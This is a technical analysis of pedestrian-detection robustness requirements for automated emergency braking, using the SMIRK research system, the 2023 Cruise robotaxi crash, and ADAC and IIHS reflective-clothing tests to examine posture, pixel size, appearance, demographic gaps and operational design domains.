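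The proposal replaces "non-upright" with specific classes: lying face down, face up or on one side; crouching; sitting or kneeling; partly collapsed; and falling. Researchers would also test upright people for comparison and follow a 30-item checklist of what to disclose. They would report recall for each posture, with the number of people tested and a confidence interval, and leave untested combinations of posture and conditions visibly blank. The person tying a shoe and the crouching child would each have a class, but wheelchair users would not, because the proposal leaves them to a possible later module.

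NUP-REPORT also asks whether the detection came in time. It defines a safety-critical miss as a person whom the system has not detected by a limit fixed before the test, such as the last point at which the car could still stop. If the car travels at speed v, the system needs time τ before the brakes take effect, and the car then slows at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

v × τ + v² / (2a)

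A car travelling at 70 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², needs about 33 m to stop. Suppose its detector finds standing people at 50 m but recognises someone lying down only at 25 m. A test that counted only eventual detection would score the two cases equally. But the car would stop in time for the standing person and hit the person lying down at about 42 km/h.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

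On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a human-driven Nissan struck the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

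| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi begins to track the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan point to a possible collision, which the software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
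| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering because of "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 6 m |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. The timeline supports this for the 36 seconds in which she was mostly walking or standing. After the Nissan hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. Once she was under the taxi, a side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

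Recognition was only part of what went wrong before the impact. The taxi braked even though it wasn't classifying her as a pedestrian at the time, because Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. SMIRK has no such fallback. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her entirely if it had started braking about half a second earlier, when she entered its lane. The timeline doesn't show how much of that delay came from losing track of her. Koopman also criticises the software's predictions, since it had tracked her until she stopped in traffic but did not treat the situation as dangerous.

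After the impact, poor recognition led to a bad decision. The software used its latest tracking data to classify the collision. The taxi's body had largely hidden the woman from its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, so her estimated position was wrong. The software classified the collision as something hitting the side of the taxi, and the taxi pulled over.

The taxi began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene. Exponent found that a mapping error had contributed to this and identified no hardware or software fault, so the crash falls within the scope of SOTIF. The taxi finally stopped because a wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, but it had not recognised that anyone was there. Better detection of people on the ground might have prevented the dragging. A rule that the taxi must stay where it is after hitting anything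 that could be a person would also have prevented it.

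## Apparent size: body height, distance and pixels

SMIRK's specification requires the detector to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size with respect to the camera". Size can mean a person's height in metres or the height of their image in pixels. The detector works only from pixels, and a nearby child can have the same pixel height as an adult farther away.

### From metres to pixels

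The two heights are related by similar triangles:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × body height / distance

Dividing a focal length by the width of one pixel on the sensor converts it to pixels. SMIRK's simulated camera has a focal length of 3.73 cm and a sensor 3.13 cm wide with 752 pixels across it, so its focal length is about 900 pixels.

| Distance | Adult, 1.75 m | Child, 1.2 m |
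|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 79 pixels | 54 pixels |
| 50 m | 32 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 80 m | 20 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 100 m | 16 pixels | 11 pixels |

The child at 50 m looks as small as the adult at 73 m. YOLOv5's finest prediction grid has cells of 8 × 8 pixels, so the child at 80 m is less than two cells tall.

A pedestrian's height in pixels also depends on the camera. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, applied the formula to the two thermal cameras they used to record their road dataset. Both produce images 480 pixels high, but one has a narrower field of view. At 50 m, a 1.75 m adult is 29 pixels tall on the wider camera and 41 on the narrower one.

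Software may also shrink the picture before the network processes it, so any limit in pixels has to refer to the picture the network receives. For example, shrinking SMIRK's pictures from 752 to 640 pixels wide would reduce the child at 50 m from 22 pixels to 18. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports tests of detectors on video from elevated cameras. At the default input size of 640 pixels, each detector made at most five detections in four frames of a scene. At 1,280 pixels, one detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. These numbers don't transfer to cars, because the cameras looked down on the pedestrians and the 640-pixel test covered only four frames.

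"Irrespective of size" therefore cannot be tested without specifying a camera and a maximum distance. SMIRK's specification gives both but sets no minimum body height. An 80 cm toddler at 50 m would be 14 pixels tall, about the same as the older child at 80 m.

### How far the detector needs to see

Developers can derive the maximum distance from the stopping distance, v × τ + v² / (2a), where v is the car's speed. For emergency braking, Feifel and colleagues set the delay τ to 0.4 s, the time the computer takes to process the image. The braking rate a is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². They add 2 m as a safety margin and 4 m for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. On a slippery road (μ = 0.3), a car at 30 km/h needs 22 m, with both parts of the stopping distance rounded up to whole metres. An adult at that distance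 is about 190 pixels tall on the camera used for Cityscapes, a set of street images, but only about 70 on SMIRK's.

The same calculation gives the following sizes for SMIRK's camera at higher speeds and on a dry road, where μ is about 0.8. It assumes that the whole distance lies between the camera and the pedestrian.

| Speed | Distance, slippery road | Adult / child | Distance, dry road | Adult / child |
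|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 22 m | 72 / 49 pixels | 15 m | 105 / 72 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 45 m | 35 / 24 pixels | 25 m | 63 / 43 pixels |
| 70 km/h | 79 m | 20 / 14 pixels | 39 m | 40 / 28 pixels |

SMIRK's 50 m limit is long enough for its top speed of 70 km/h on a dry road, but only for speeds up to about 53 km/h on the slippery road. The published summary of SMIRK's ODD requires clear weather but doesn't mention road grip.

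### Miss rates by pixel height

Gauerhof and colleagues measured how their detector's log-average miss rate varied with pixel height on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars.

| Height in pixels | Unoccluded | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
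| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

Small pedestrians were by far the hardest to find, but the largest were harder to find than medium-sized ones. This difference appears in all three columns, so it is probably not due to chance, although the table doesn't give the number of people in each group. Gauerhof and colleagues don't explain it, but very large figures may have been rare in the training data or may have been partly outside the picture. The "irrespective of size" requirement therefore needs testing at both ends of the range.

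Pixel height doesn't determine the miss rate by itself either. In pictures with snow on the ground, the miss rate for unoccluded people of 50–75 pixels was 39.30%, more than seven percentage points lower than in the full set.

These figures are from 2020, for a detector built on a compact network. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 newer detectors, 11 for each of four designs, and tested them on Cityscapes street images. For clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall, each design's average log-average miss rate was between 3.8% and 5.2%. For smaller ones, it was between 9.0% and 12.4%. The newer detectors do much better, but they still miss small pedestrians more often than large ones. The ranking of the designs also depended on pedestrian size. The design with the worst score for small pedestrians had the second-best score for large ones, although the differences between the designs'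 scores for large pedestrians were partly within the margin of error. Developers who choose a detector by its overall score may therefore be choosing the one best at finding distant people.

Miss rates can be even lower for people nearby. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 3% of the visible pedestrians in test images from KITTI, another dataset recorded from a car. The visible pedestrians it detected were 13 m away on average.

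Benchmarks often ignore people less than 50 pixels tall. On SMIRK's camera, this cutoff would exclude adults beyond 32 m and 1.2 m children beyond 22 m, so a good benchmark score might not measure performance in the outer part of the 50 m range. Arbez and colleagues included people as short as 10 pixels if a human annotator could identify them. More than 35% of the people in their thermal test images were 29 pixels tall or shorter. If the requirement covers everyone a human can recognise, it may cover many people these benchmarks leave out.

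### SMIRK's results for children

Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK's detector on three adult figures and kept the simulator's only child for the verification images. The detector had therefore never seen a child before the test. Their published counts, with the input monitor switched on, give these miss rates:

| Distance | Children present | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 m | 28,964 | 249 | 0.86% |
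| 50–80 m | 21,732 | 45 | 0.21% |
| Beyond 80 m | 16,838 | 4,035 | 24% |

In terms of recall, SMIRK found 99.4% of children within 80 m and 76% of those beyond it. (Borg and colleagues' figure of 0.81% for children within 50 m again divides by all images.)

Within 50 m, children were no harder to detect than adults. They made up a third of the pedestrians at that range but only 249 of the 2,927 misses, and the input monitor caused 203 of those 249 by cancelling correct detections. But beyond 80 m, SMIRK missed 4,035 of 16,838 children and only 10 of 33,688 adults.

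Some of the distant misses could be due to the scoring. If a child's reference box is 12 pixels tall and 4 wide, a predicted box of the same size that is 2 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as a miss. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a high IoU is hard to achieve with so few pixels. But the detector produced only 507 false positives in the pictures of children beyond 80 m, so badly placed boxes can explain at most 507 of the 4,035 misses. In the other cases, the detector drew no box with enough confidence.

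The results can't separate the effect of small size from that of an unfamiliar figure. If the child was 1.2 m tall, they appeared 11 to 14 pixels tall at 80–100 m. The adults in the training images were up to 100 m away, where they appeared about 16 pixels tall. Beyond about 69 m, the child therefore appeared smaller than any adult in the training images.

### Does a range limit solve the problem?

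Borg and colleagues label the results for children beyond 80 m as outside the ODD, but the published summary of the ODD contains no such limit. Under SYS-ML-REQ1, one of SMIRK's safety requirements, the detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds, whatever the distance. If a child runs at 4 m/s towards a car travelling at 70 km/h, both speeds that SMIRK's ODD allows, the radar triggers the detector at 94 m.

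On a dry road, missing the child at that distance would probably do no harm. The gap shrinks to 80 m in 0.6 seconds. With a half-second delay, the car again needs about 33 m to stop, and the child runs another 12 m in that time. The car therefore has to react by the time the gap is 45 m, about a second and a half after the child comes within 80 m. On the slippery road, a car at 70 km/h needs 79 m to stop even if the child stands still, so the detector would have to work up to the distance at which SMIRK's results for children drop sharply.

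A range limit solves the problem if developers derive it from the stopping distance and then show that the detector works up to that limit for the shortest person covered. Setting the limit where the detector starts to fail only excludes those failures from the requirement. SMIRK only partly follows the first approach. Its developers checked the four-second trigger against braking distances at different speeds, but they took the 50 m in the size requirement from a study of a different car at a lower speed.

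If the detector can't detect pedestrians far enough away, developers can lower the car's maximum speed or change the camera. To make a child at 79 m look as tall as one at 50 m does now, SMIRK's camera would need a focal length of about 1,420 pixels. With the same number of pixels, its field of view would shrink from 45 to about 30 degrees. More people would be outside the picture or at its edge, where SMIRK already misses 16% of them. A sensor with more pixels would keep the wider view, but the network would have to process more pixels in the same time.

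### Children in the CARLA experiments

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) report a more serious failure to detect children. They connected YOLOv5s, the small network SMIRK also uses, to an automatic brake in the driving simulator CARLA. Unlike SMIRK's developers, they started with a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Experiment | What varied | Runs | Result |
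|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | pedestrian, clothing, direction, place | 25 | unreliable for adults and children |
| Size | adult or child | not stated | consistently too little confidence to brake for children; adults fairly stable |
| Distance and direction | near or far, left or right | 15 per combination and pedestrian type | failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Clothing | brightness and contrast | 15 for each type | children unreliable; at least one late stop for a brightly dressed adult |
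| Weather | 50% fog | 5 for each type | children consistently missed; adults sometimes detected late |

Bennaceur and colleagues then tried several remedies. A larger version of the network was more accurate overall, but the car still braked too late at short distances. They attribute this to the computing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per picture. This explanation is hard to believe, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the additional 1.6 milliseconds.

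Training on 50 labelled failures made almost no difference. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut the collision rate from 100% to 0% in normal weather in the scenarios that had previously failed, and in the fog the car braked successfully every time. In a separate test, the researchers left the detector unchanged and made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs, compared with every run before the change.

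These results are evidence against the idea that the children had too few pixels to be detected. After the extra training, the detector could find them, although the camera and the children's height hadn't changed. The gentle braking also worked, so in most runs the original detector had already given the child some confidence, but not enough.

Bennaceur and colleagues describe the system as simplified and say that repeated, controlled comparisons are still needed. They report neither the children's pixel heights nor the false-alarm rate after the extra training. That training also used images from the CARLA simulator, so the detector may have learned to recognise the simulator's child figures rather than children in general.

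### Separating height from proportions and clothing

Children are not only shorter than adults but also have larger heads and shorter legs relative to their bodies, and they often wear different clothes. Any of these differences could lower the detector's confidence, especially if it was trained mostly on adults.

One way to separate such causes is to compare similar cases. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, 2023) tested a network that labels every pixel of a picture, using 24,424 pedestrians from CARLA. They first compared its average performance on different human figures. Then they paired each pedestrian with the most similar one of another figure, based on factors such as distance, number of pixels and how much of the body was visible, and averaged the differences within the pairs. If a gap disappears after matching, the figure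 probably didn't cause it. They found that the figure was responsible for the worse performance in only some cases.

Matching alone can't settle the question for children, because a child and an adult can't match in both distance and height in the picture. By the projection formula, a 1.2 m child appears shorter than a 1.75 m adult at the same distance. A tester could compare a child at 50 m with an adult at 73 m, who would appear about the same height, but the child's feet would be lower in the picture and the background would be different.

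A simulator can avoid this by changing the figures' heights. Testers could place four figures at the same spots, making the same movements: a normal adult, the same adult shrunk to 1.2 m, a normal child, and the same child enlarged to 1.75 m. Each would appear once in the adult's clothes and once in the child's, resized to fit.

- The difference between the normal and the shrunken adult measures the effect of height.
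- The difference between the shrunken adult and the normal child, in the same clothes, measures the effect of body proportions.
- The difference between the same child in the two sets of clothes measures the effect of clothing.

The testers should run the experiment on two detectors, one trained only on adults and one trained on both adults and children, with equally small figures in both training sets. If the gap between the child and the shrunken adult disappears with the second detector, the cause was unfamiliarity with children.

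Researchers can't change an adult's height in real street scenes, so they have to compare children and adults of similar pixel height. Demographic audits that include age need this control too. Partly hidden pedestrians were farther away on average than visible ones, so *Occlusion for Free* uses a similar control and compares the two groups within fixed distance bands.

If children are harder to detect only because they occupy fewer pixels, the remedy is a better camera or a lower speed. If their proportions or clothing are the cause, adding more pictures of children to the training data could help without any change to the car.

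## Appearance: clothing, skin, age and carried objects

SMIRK's fourth robustness requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". Appearance can be defined as everything about a person that can change while their pose, position and height in the picture stay the same.

Some differences in appearance affect only the surface, such as coat colour, a reflective strip or skin tone. Others alter the outline. A long skirt hides the gap between the legs, a hood hides the neck, and a backpack adds a hump in side view. A carnival costume can do all of this at once. Age is also partly a matter of appearance, because children's proportions and clothing differ from those of adults.

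Carried objects also complicate the scoring. Suppose an adult 1.75 m tall pushes a pram across the road and appears 100 pixels tall and 40 wide. A pram that sticks out 1 m in front adds about 57 pixels to the width. If the reference box covers only the adult and the detector's box covers both, their IoU is 4,000 / 9,700 = 0.41, so the adult counts as missed even though braking would be right. An umbrella tilted into the rain may instead hide the person's head and shoulders from the camera.

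Developers can't list every appearance a pedestrian might have. A tester can divide distance (zero to 50 m in the requirement) and speed (up to 15 km/h for SMIRK's pedestrians) into classes without leaving gaps, but outfits have no such range. Even a crude catalogue of ten colours above the waist, ten below, five kinds of headwear and six carried objects gives 3,000 combinations, and it still leaves out someone in a wedding dress or someone carrying a mattress. Read literally, "appearance" also includes clothing designed to deceive detectors, but SOTIF doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

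### Appearance and contrast

A detector may miss a person in a dark coat because it has learned little about such coats, or because the coat barely differs from what is behind it. The second problem is one of contrast, which depends on the background and the light as well as on the person:

contrast = (brightness of person − brightness of background) / brightness of background

Under the same light, the brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the share of light it reflects. Suppose a white coat and fresh snow each reflect 80% of the light, asphalt 10% and a black coat 5%.

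| Coat | Against asphalt | Against snow |
|---|---|---|
| White | +7 | 0 |
| Black | −0.5 | −0.94 |

A white coat stands out against asphalt but is hard to see against snow, so a tester who photographed white coats only against asphalt would conclude that white is easy to detect. Contrast may also help explain why the detector in the York and Bosch study missed fewer small pedestrians when there was snow on the ground, since dark winter clothes stand out against it.

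At night, headlights reach a pedestrian on the road but not the field behind, so even a dull coat can be brighter than its background. Retroreflective material, used on safety clothing, sends light back towards its source. Drivers sit close to the headlights, so they can see it from up to about 200 m away, according to *Automatické nouzové brzdění má problém s reflexními prvky, říká studie*, an article in the Czech car magazine Auto.cz. A camera behind the windscreen receives the same bright reflection. If contrast were all that mattered, such clothing should make pedestrians easier for an emergency braking system to find, and three organisations have tested this on real cars.

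### ADAC's night test

In October 2026, ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, published a test of six current cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The testers modelled it on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme.

The testers began with an adult dummy and a child dummy in the dark, neither in reflective clothing. They drove each car at several speeds and used the highest speed at which it could still avoid the collision as its reference speed for that scenario. They then changed the dummies' clothing.

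| Dummy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | all six cars avoided the collision |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | nearly all cars failed to recognise the dummy, or did so far too late |
| Child in dark clothing | all six cars recognised the dummy |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | nearly every system failed |

Construction workers, rescue services, the police and ADAC's own roadside patrols wear the kind of workwear that caused the failures. The Mercedes was the only car to recognise the child in reflective clothing, who ran into the road from behind a parked car. With the workwear, however, it warned too late or braked only partly and could not entirely prevent a collision, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, an Austrian newspaper report. So none of the six cars coped with both the workwear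 and the child's reflective clothing.

The choice of speed makes the test severe. At its reference speed a car has little or no time to spare, so even a short delay causes a collision. If a car at speed v needs the whole remaining distance to stop, braking at a constant rate a, and it starts t seconds late, it hits the dummy at

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t)

At 40 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s², braking a fifth of a second too late leads to an impact at about 21 km/h. A car that fails this test might therefore still avoid the same dummy at a lower speed. But ADAC reports that some cars didn't recognise the dummy at all. The result for the plain vest is also more impressive than it looks, because the cars passed the test at a speed that left little margin for delay.

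ADAC says the cars' results can't be compared directly because each car had its own reference speed. Suppose one car fails with workwear at its reference speed of 60 km/h, and another passes at its reference speed of 30 km/h. The first may still be the better car, as it might have stopped from 30 or even 50 km/h. To rank the cars, the testers would have had to find each car's highest safe speed for each outfit. The club's announcement gives neither the reference speeds nor the number of runs, so readers can't work out how much performance each car lost.

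According to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a spokesman said the results could not be applied to other vehicles, but he suspected similar problems in cars with the same systems, especially models from the same manufacturer group.

### Why did the cars fail?

ADAC did not establish a specific cause for any car's failure. It believes that the fault lies less in the sensors than in the software that classifies what they detect, and that manufacturers could therefore fix many cars with an update. The Mercedes recognised the reflective child dummy, so a car can do this, but that doesn't explain what went wrong in the other five. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that the six cars included some with a camera alone and some with a camera and radar, so the results can't be blamed on one type of sensor.

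The spokesman quoted by dpa-AFX said the club's experts suspect that the systems are confused by reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers or on the clothes of a cycling child. This fits the difference in results between the vest, which leaves the legs dark, and the workwear. But the workwear also has more reflective material overall. Testers could separate the two explanations by dressing the dummy in the work jacket alone and then in the work trousers alone.

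The child's results are similarly ambiguous. The testers added a school bag when they changed the child's outfit from dark to reflective, so the published results can't show whether the reflectors, the bag or the combination caused the failures. Reflectors and school bags are both normal for a child walking to school on a winter morning, so the failures matter for safety whatever the cause. But a developer needs to know the cause to fix them.

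### The IIHS test of clothing and light

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a related problem in January 2025. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* describes tests of a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The institute reports that pedestrian emergency braking has a negligible effect on crash risk on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

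The cars approached at 40 km/h with dipped headlights. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a fully retroreflective jacket, or reflective strips on the shoulders, elbows, forearms, waist, knees and calves. The road was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux, roughly the range of street lighting. Auto.cz gives the average speed reduction for each combination, where 100% means the car always stopped in time.

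| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
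| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table also sets a lower limit on how often the cars hit the dummy. An average of 0% means that the car never slowed down, so the Honda hit the dummy in every run under eight of the 12 combinations, and the Mazda under three. If each combination had the same number of runs, that is at least two-thirds of the Honda's runs and at least a quarter of the Mazda's. The true shares are higher, because an average below 100% means that at least one run ended without a full stop. The average was below 100% in all 12 combinations for the Honda and the Mazda, but in only one for the Subaru.

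Averages in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. The Honda's 62% for white clothes at 20 lux could mean that it slowed to about 15 km/h every time, or that it stopped in most runs and barely braked in the others. The car would hit the dummy much harder in the worst runs of the second case than in the first case.

Across all three cars and light levels, the average reduction was largest for white clothes (62%), followed by black (55%), the jacket (53%) and the strips (31%). The Subaru's near-perfect results raise all four averages, and without that car they are 43% for white, 32% for black, 29% for the jacket and zero for the strips.

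The effect of clothing depended on the light, which is the most important result for a robustness test, but these averages hide it. On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 23 percentage points more for the jacket than for black clothes. At 20 lux, it slowed by 22 points more for the black clothes. Statisticians call this an interaction. Testers who had used only one light level could have concluded that the jacket helps or hinders the Mazda, depending on the level they chose.

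Averaging over the outfits would also be misleading, because street lighting did not improve the Mazda's results for all of them. Its mean speed reduction across the four outfits rose from 30% on the unlit road to 45% at 20 lux, but nearly all of that improvement came from the black clothes. The result rose by 9 points for the jacket, fell by 6 for white clothes and stayed at zero for the strips. The Honda did worse with white clothes at 20 lux than at 10. With so few conditions, some of these differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the results for the strips, for which neither car slowed down at any light level.

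ADAC's suspicion about low reflectors fits part of this pattern, since the strips on the knees and calves did worse than the jacket, which covers only the upper body. But low reflectors can't explain why the Honda did not brake for the jacket either, even at 20 lux, where it reduced its speed by 39% for black clothes. Both tests' results could have the same cause if very bright patches anywhere on the body make a person look unlike the pedestrians in the training data, but neither organisation tested this idea. The manufacturers could test it using their detectors' confidence scores and training images.

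The CR-V is also an example of how little a good rating may reveal about the effect of clothing on pedestrian detection. IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" at night, one of the better grades, and the Forester "superior", the highest. It had not rated the CX-5 at night.

A third test also had mixed results. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the American motoring club AAA drove four cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a robotic adult pedestrian crossing a closed course, by day and by night. AAA, which also has roadside assistance staff to protect, called the recent improvements in these systems promising but said that their mixed performance with high-visibility clothing showed a need for more refinement and testing.

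### What the clothing tests mean for the requirement

People see a pedestrian in reflective workwear better than one in dark clothes, but most of the cars ADAC tested detected the one in dark clothes better. The human-referenced reading, which limits the requirement to what people can see, may excuse a developer's system for missing people in dark clothes at night, but not for missing people in reflective clothing.

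The tests show that a change of clothes, with no change in pose or size, can turn a successful emergency stop into a collision in cars on sale to the public. They don't isolate the pedestrian detector, because each car combines detection, tracking and a decision to brake, and a fault in any of these could produce the same collision. They also don't show that SMIRK would fail, because its ODD is limited to daylight.

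Pedestrians should still wear reflectors. ADAC says the gain in visibility clearly outweighs the risk that automatic emergency braking acts late or not at all, though its announcement gives no figures to support this. The reasoning is sound when the driver is attentive, sees the reflector early and slows down before automatic braking is needed. The pedestrian most at risk is one wearing reflective clothing in front of a distracted driver, because emergency braking is then the last protection.

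Pedestrian emergency braking has been compulsory for all newly registered cars since July 2026, dpa-AFX reports, but the legal requirements do not include ADAC's clothing scenario.

### Age, gender and skin tone

Clothing tests change what one dummy wears, while demographic audits compare how often a detector finds different groups of people in real street images. An early audit, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), labelled pedestrians by skin tone in BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology, and compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones. Detectors generally performed worse on people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor occlusion explained the difference.

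In a broader 2023 audit, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, after adding 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. The detection rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and 7.52 points higher for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. The gap between men and women was only 1.1 points.

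*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later version of the same work, reports a 20.14-point gap between children and adults as its main finding. It also reports significant differences between men and women at night, so demographic gaps, like the effects of clothing, can depend on lighting.

The evidence is strongest for age. But part of the recognition gap between age groups may come from size, so only the gap that remains among people of similar pixel height counts as evidence of a failure to meet the appearance requirement.

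Skin tone is hard to see when a pedestrian appears small in the image. A head is roughly an eighth of a person's height, so on SMIRK's camera an adult's head is about ten pixels tall at 20 m and four at 50 m, and a hat or scarf may cover most of it. Human labellers have the same difficulty, which is probably why Li, Chen and colleagues had nearly six times as many labels for age as for skin tone. Their skin-tone results therefore rest mostly on people whose skin a labeller could see, who were likely closer to the camera and in better light than the average pedestrian.

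A detection gap between skin tones can also arise indirectly. If people with darker skin appear more often in one district of a city, they may also appear more often against certain buildings or in certain light. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern ruled out two such explanations, but no audit of street images can rule out all of them. A simulator could do so by changing only a figure's skin and keeping the clothes, place and light the same, though its result would depend on how realistically it renders skin.

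These audits tested detectors that researchers can download. Carmakers keep their own detectors private, so the figures can't be applied to the six cars in ADAC's test or to any other car on sale.

### The people in the test data

Developers can find such gaps only if the relevant people appear in their test images, and SMIRK's images show only eight simulated figures in total. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three adults, used the child and two other adults for the verification images, and used the remaining two figures for the internal tests.

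Keeping the figures separate was good practice, because the detector could not pass verification by recognising a figure it had already seen. But the 202,712 pedestrians in the verification images are three simulated people, each shown about 67,600 times, and three people are far too few for a statistical claim about pedestrians in general. The images vary in distance, direction and speed but hardly in appearance, since each figure has one body, one face and one set of clothes.

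For the same reason, a difference in results between two figures can't show which aspect of appearance caused it. For example, SMIRK's input monitor rejected the construction worker in some images, but he differs from the other figures in more than his work clothes. If the simulator allowed it, the developers could dress all eight figures in each of the eight outfits, resized to fit. The 64 combinations would separate the effects of clothes and body, though they would still include only eight outfits.

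Real street images are more varied but also have gaps. JAAD, the video dataset that Gauerhof and colleagues used, shows real people in their own clothes, but it lacks people with disabilities, people carrying umbrellas and variety in skin colour. Other data, such as PMMA's images of people with mobility aids, could fill some of these gaps.

A group that is absent from the test images does not affect the overall miss rate. A detector could miss every person with an umbrella on a real road, and its miss rate on a test set without umbrellas would be the same. Adding more images of the same kinds of people would not reveal this failure.

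## All situations in the operational design domain

SMIRK's "all situations" requirement covers pose, size, appearance, light, weather, the road, the state of the camera and anything else that can differ between encounters. Within the 50 m range and the camera's view, only the operational design domain (ODD) limits the requirement, so its scope depends on how the developers define that domain.

### ODD, scenario, situation and training data

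Gauerhof and colleagues take their definition of the operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, time of day and weather, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Each system has its own ODD, so one car may be inside its ODD while another on the same street is outside its own.

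ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the set of conditions in the place where the car will operate. If a town has fog in winter and the car's ODD excludes fog, the target domain includes a condition outside the ODD, and the developers need safety measures for it.

Three other terms are easy to confuse with the ODD.

| Term | Meaning | Example from SMIRK |
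|---|---|---|
| ODD | limits on the operating conditions | rural road, clear daylight, at most one pedestrian |
| Scenario | a script of who does what, and when | a child starts 40 m ahead and crosses from the left at 2 m/s |
| Situation | one concrete case that the car meets | that child in mid-stride on the centre line, in that light, with the car doing 62 km/h |
| Training distribution | how often each kind of image occurs in the training data | three adults walking and running, no children |

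ISO recommends testing scenarios outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in conditions it was not designed for.

The training distribution can lack conditions that are in the ODD and contain others that are outside it. Gauerhof and colleagues' ODD includes fog, but their images contain none. Their images also contain streets in North America, which their ODD excludes.

A little notation makes the requirement more exact. Let a stand for the values of every attribute that the ODD mentions, such as speed and weather, and let u stand for everything else about a situation. If A is the set of values the ODD permits, the requirement becomes:

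for every a in A and every u, the detector performs as required

Developers choose A and can make it as small as they like. The ODD puts no limit on u.

### How taxonomies describe an ODD

A taxonomy is a grouped checklist of attributes that helps developers avoid forgetting one. ISO 34503 and BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, use the same three top-level groups. SMIRK's ODD fits into them as follows.

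| Group | Attributes it covers | SMIRK's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, lanes, road surface and edges, junctions, structures | single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, among open green fields |
| Environmental conditions | weather, particles in the air, light, data connections | clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no dirt on the sensors |
| Dynamic elements | other road users and the car itself | at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving at a constant speed below 15 km/h in a constant direction; no other traffic; car at up to 70 km/h with its headlights off |

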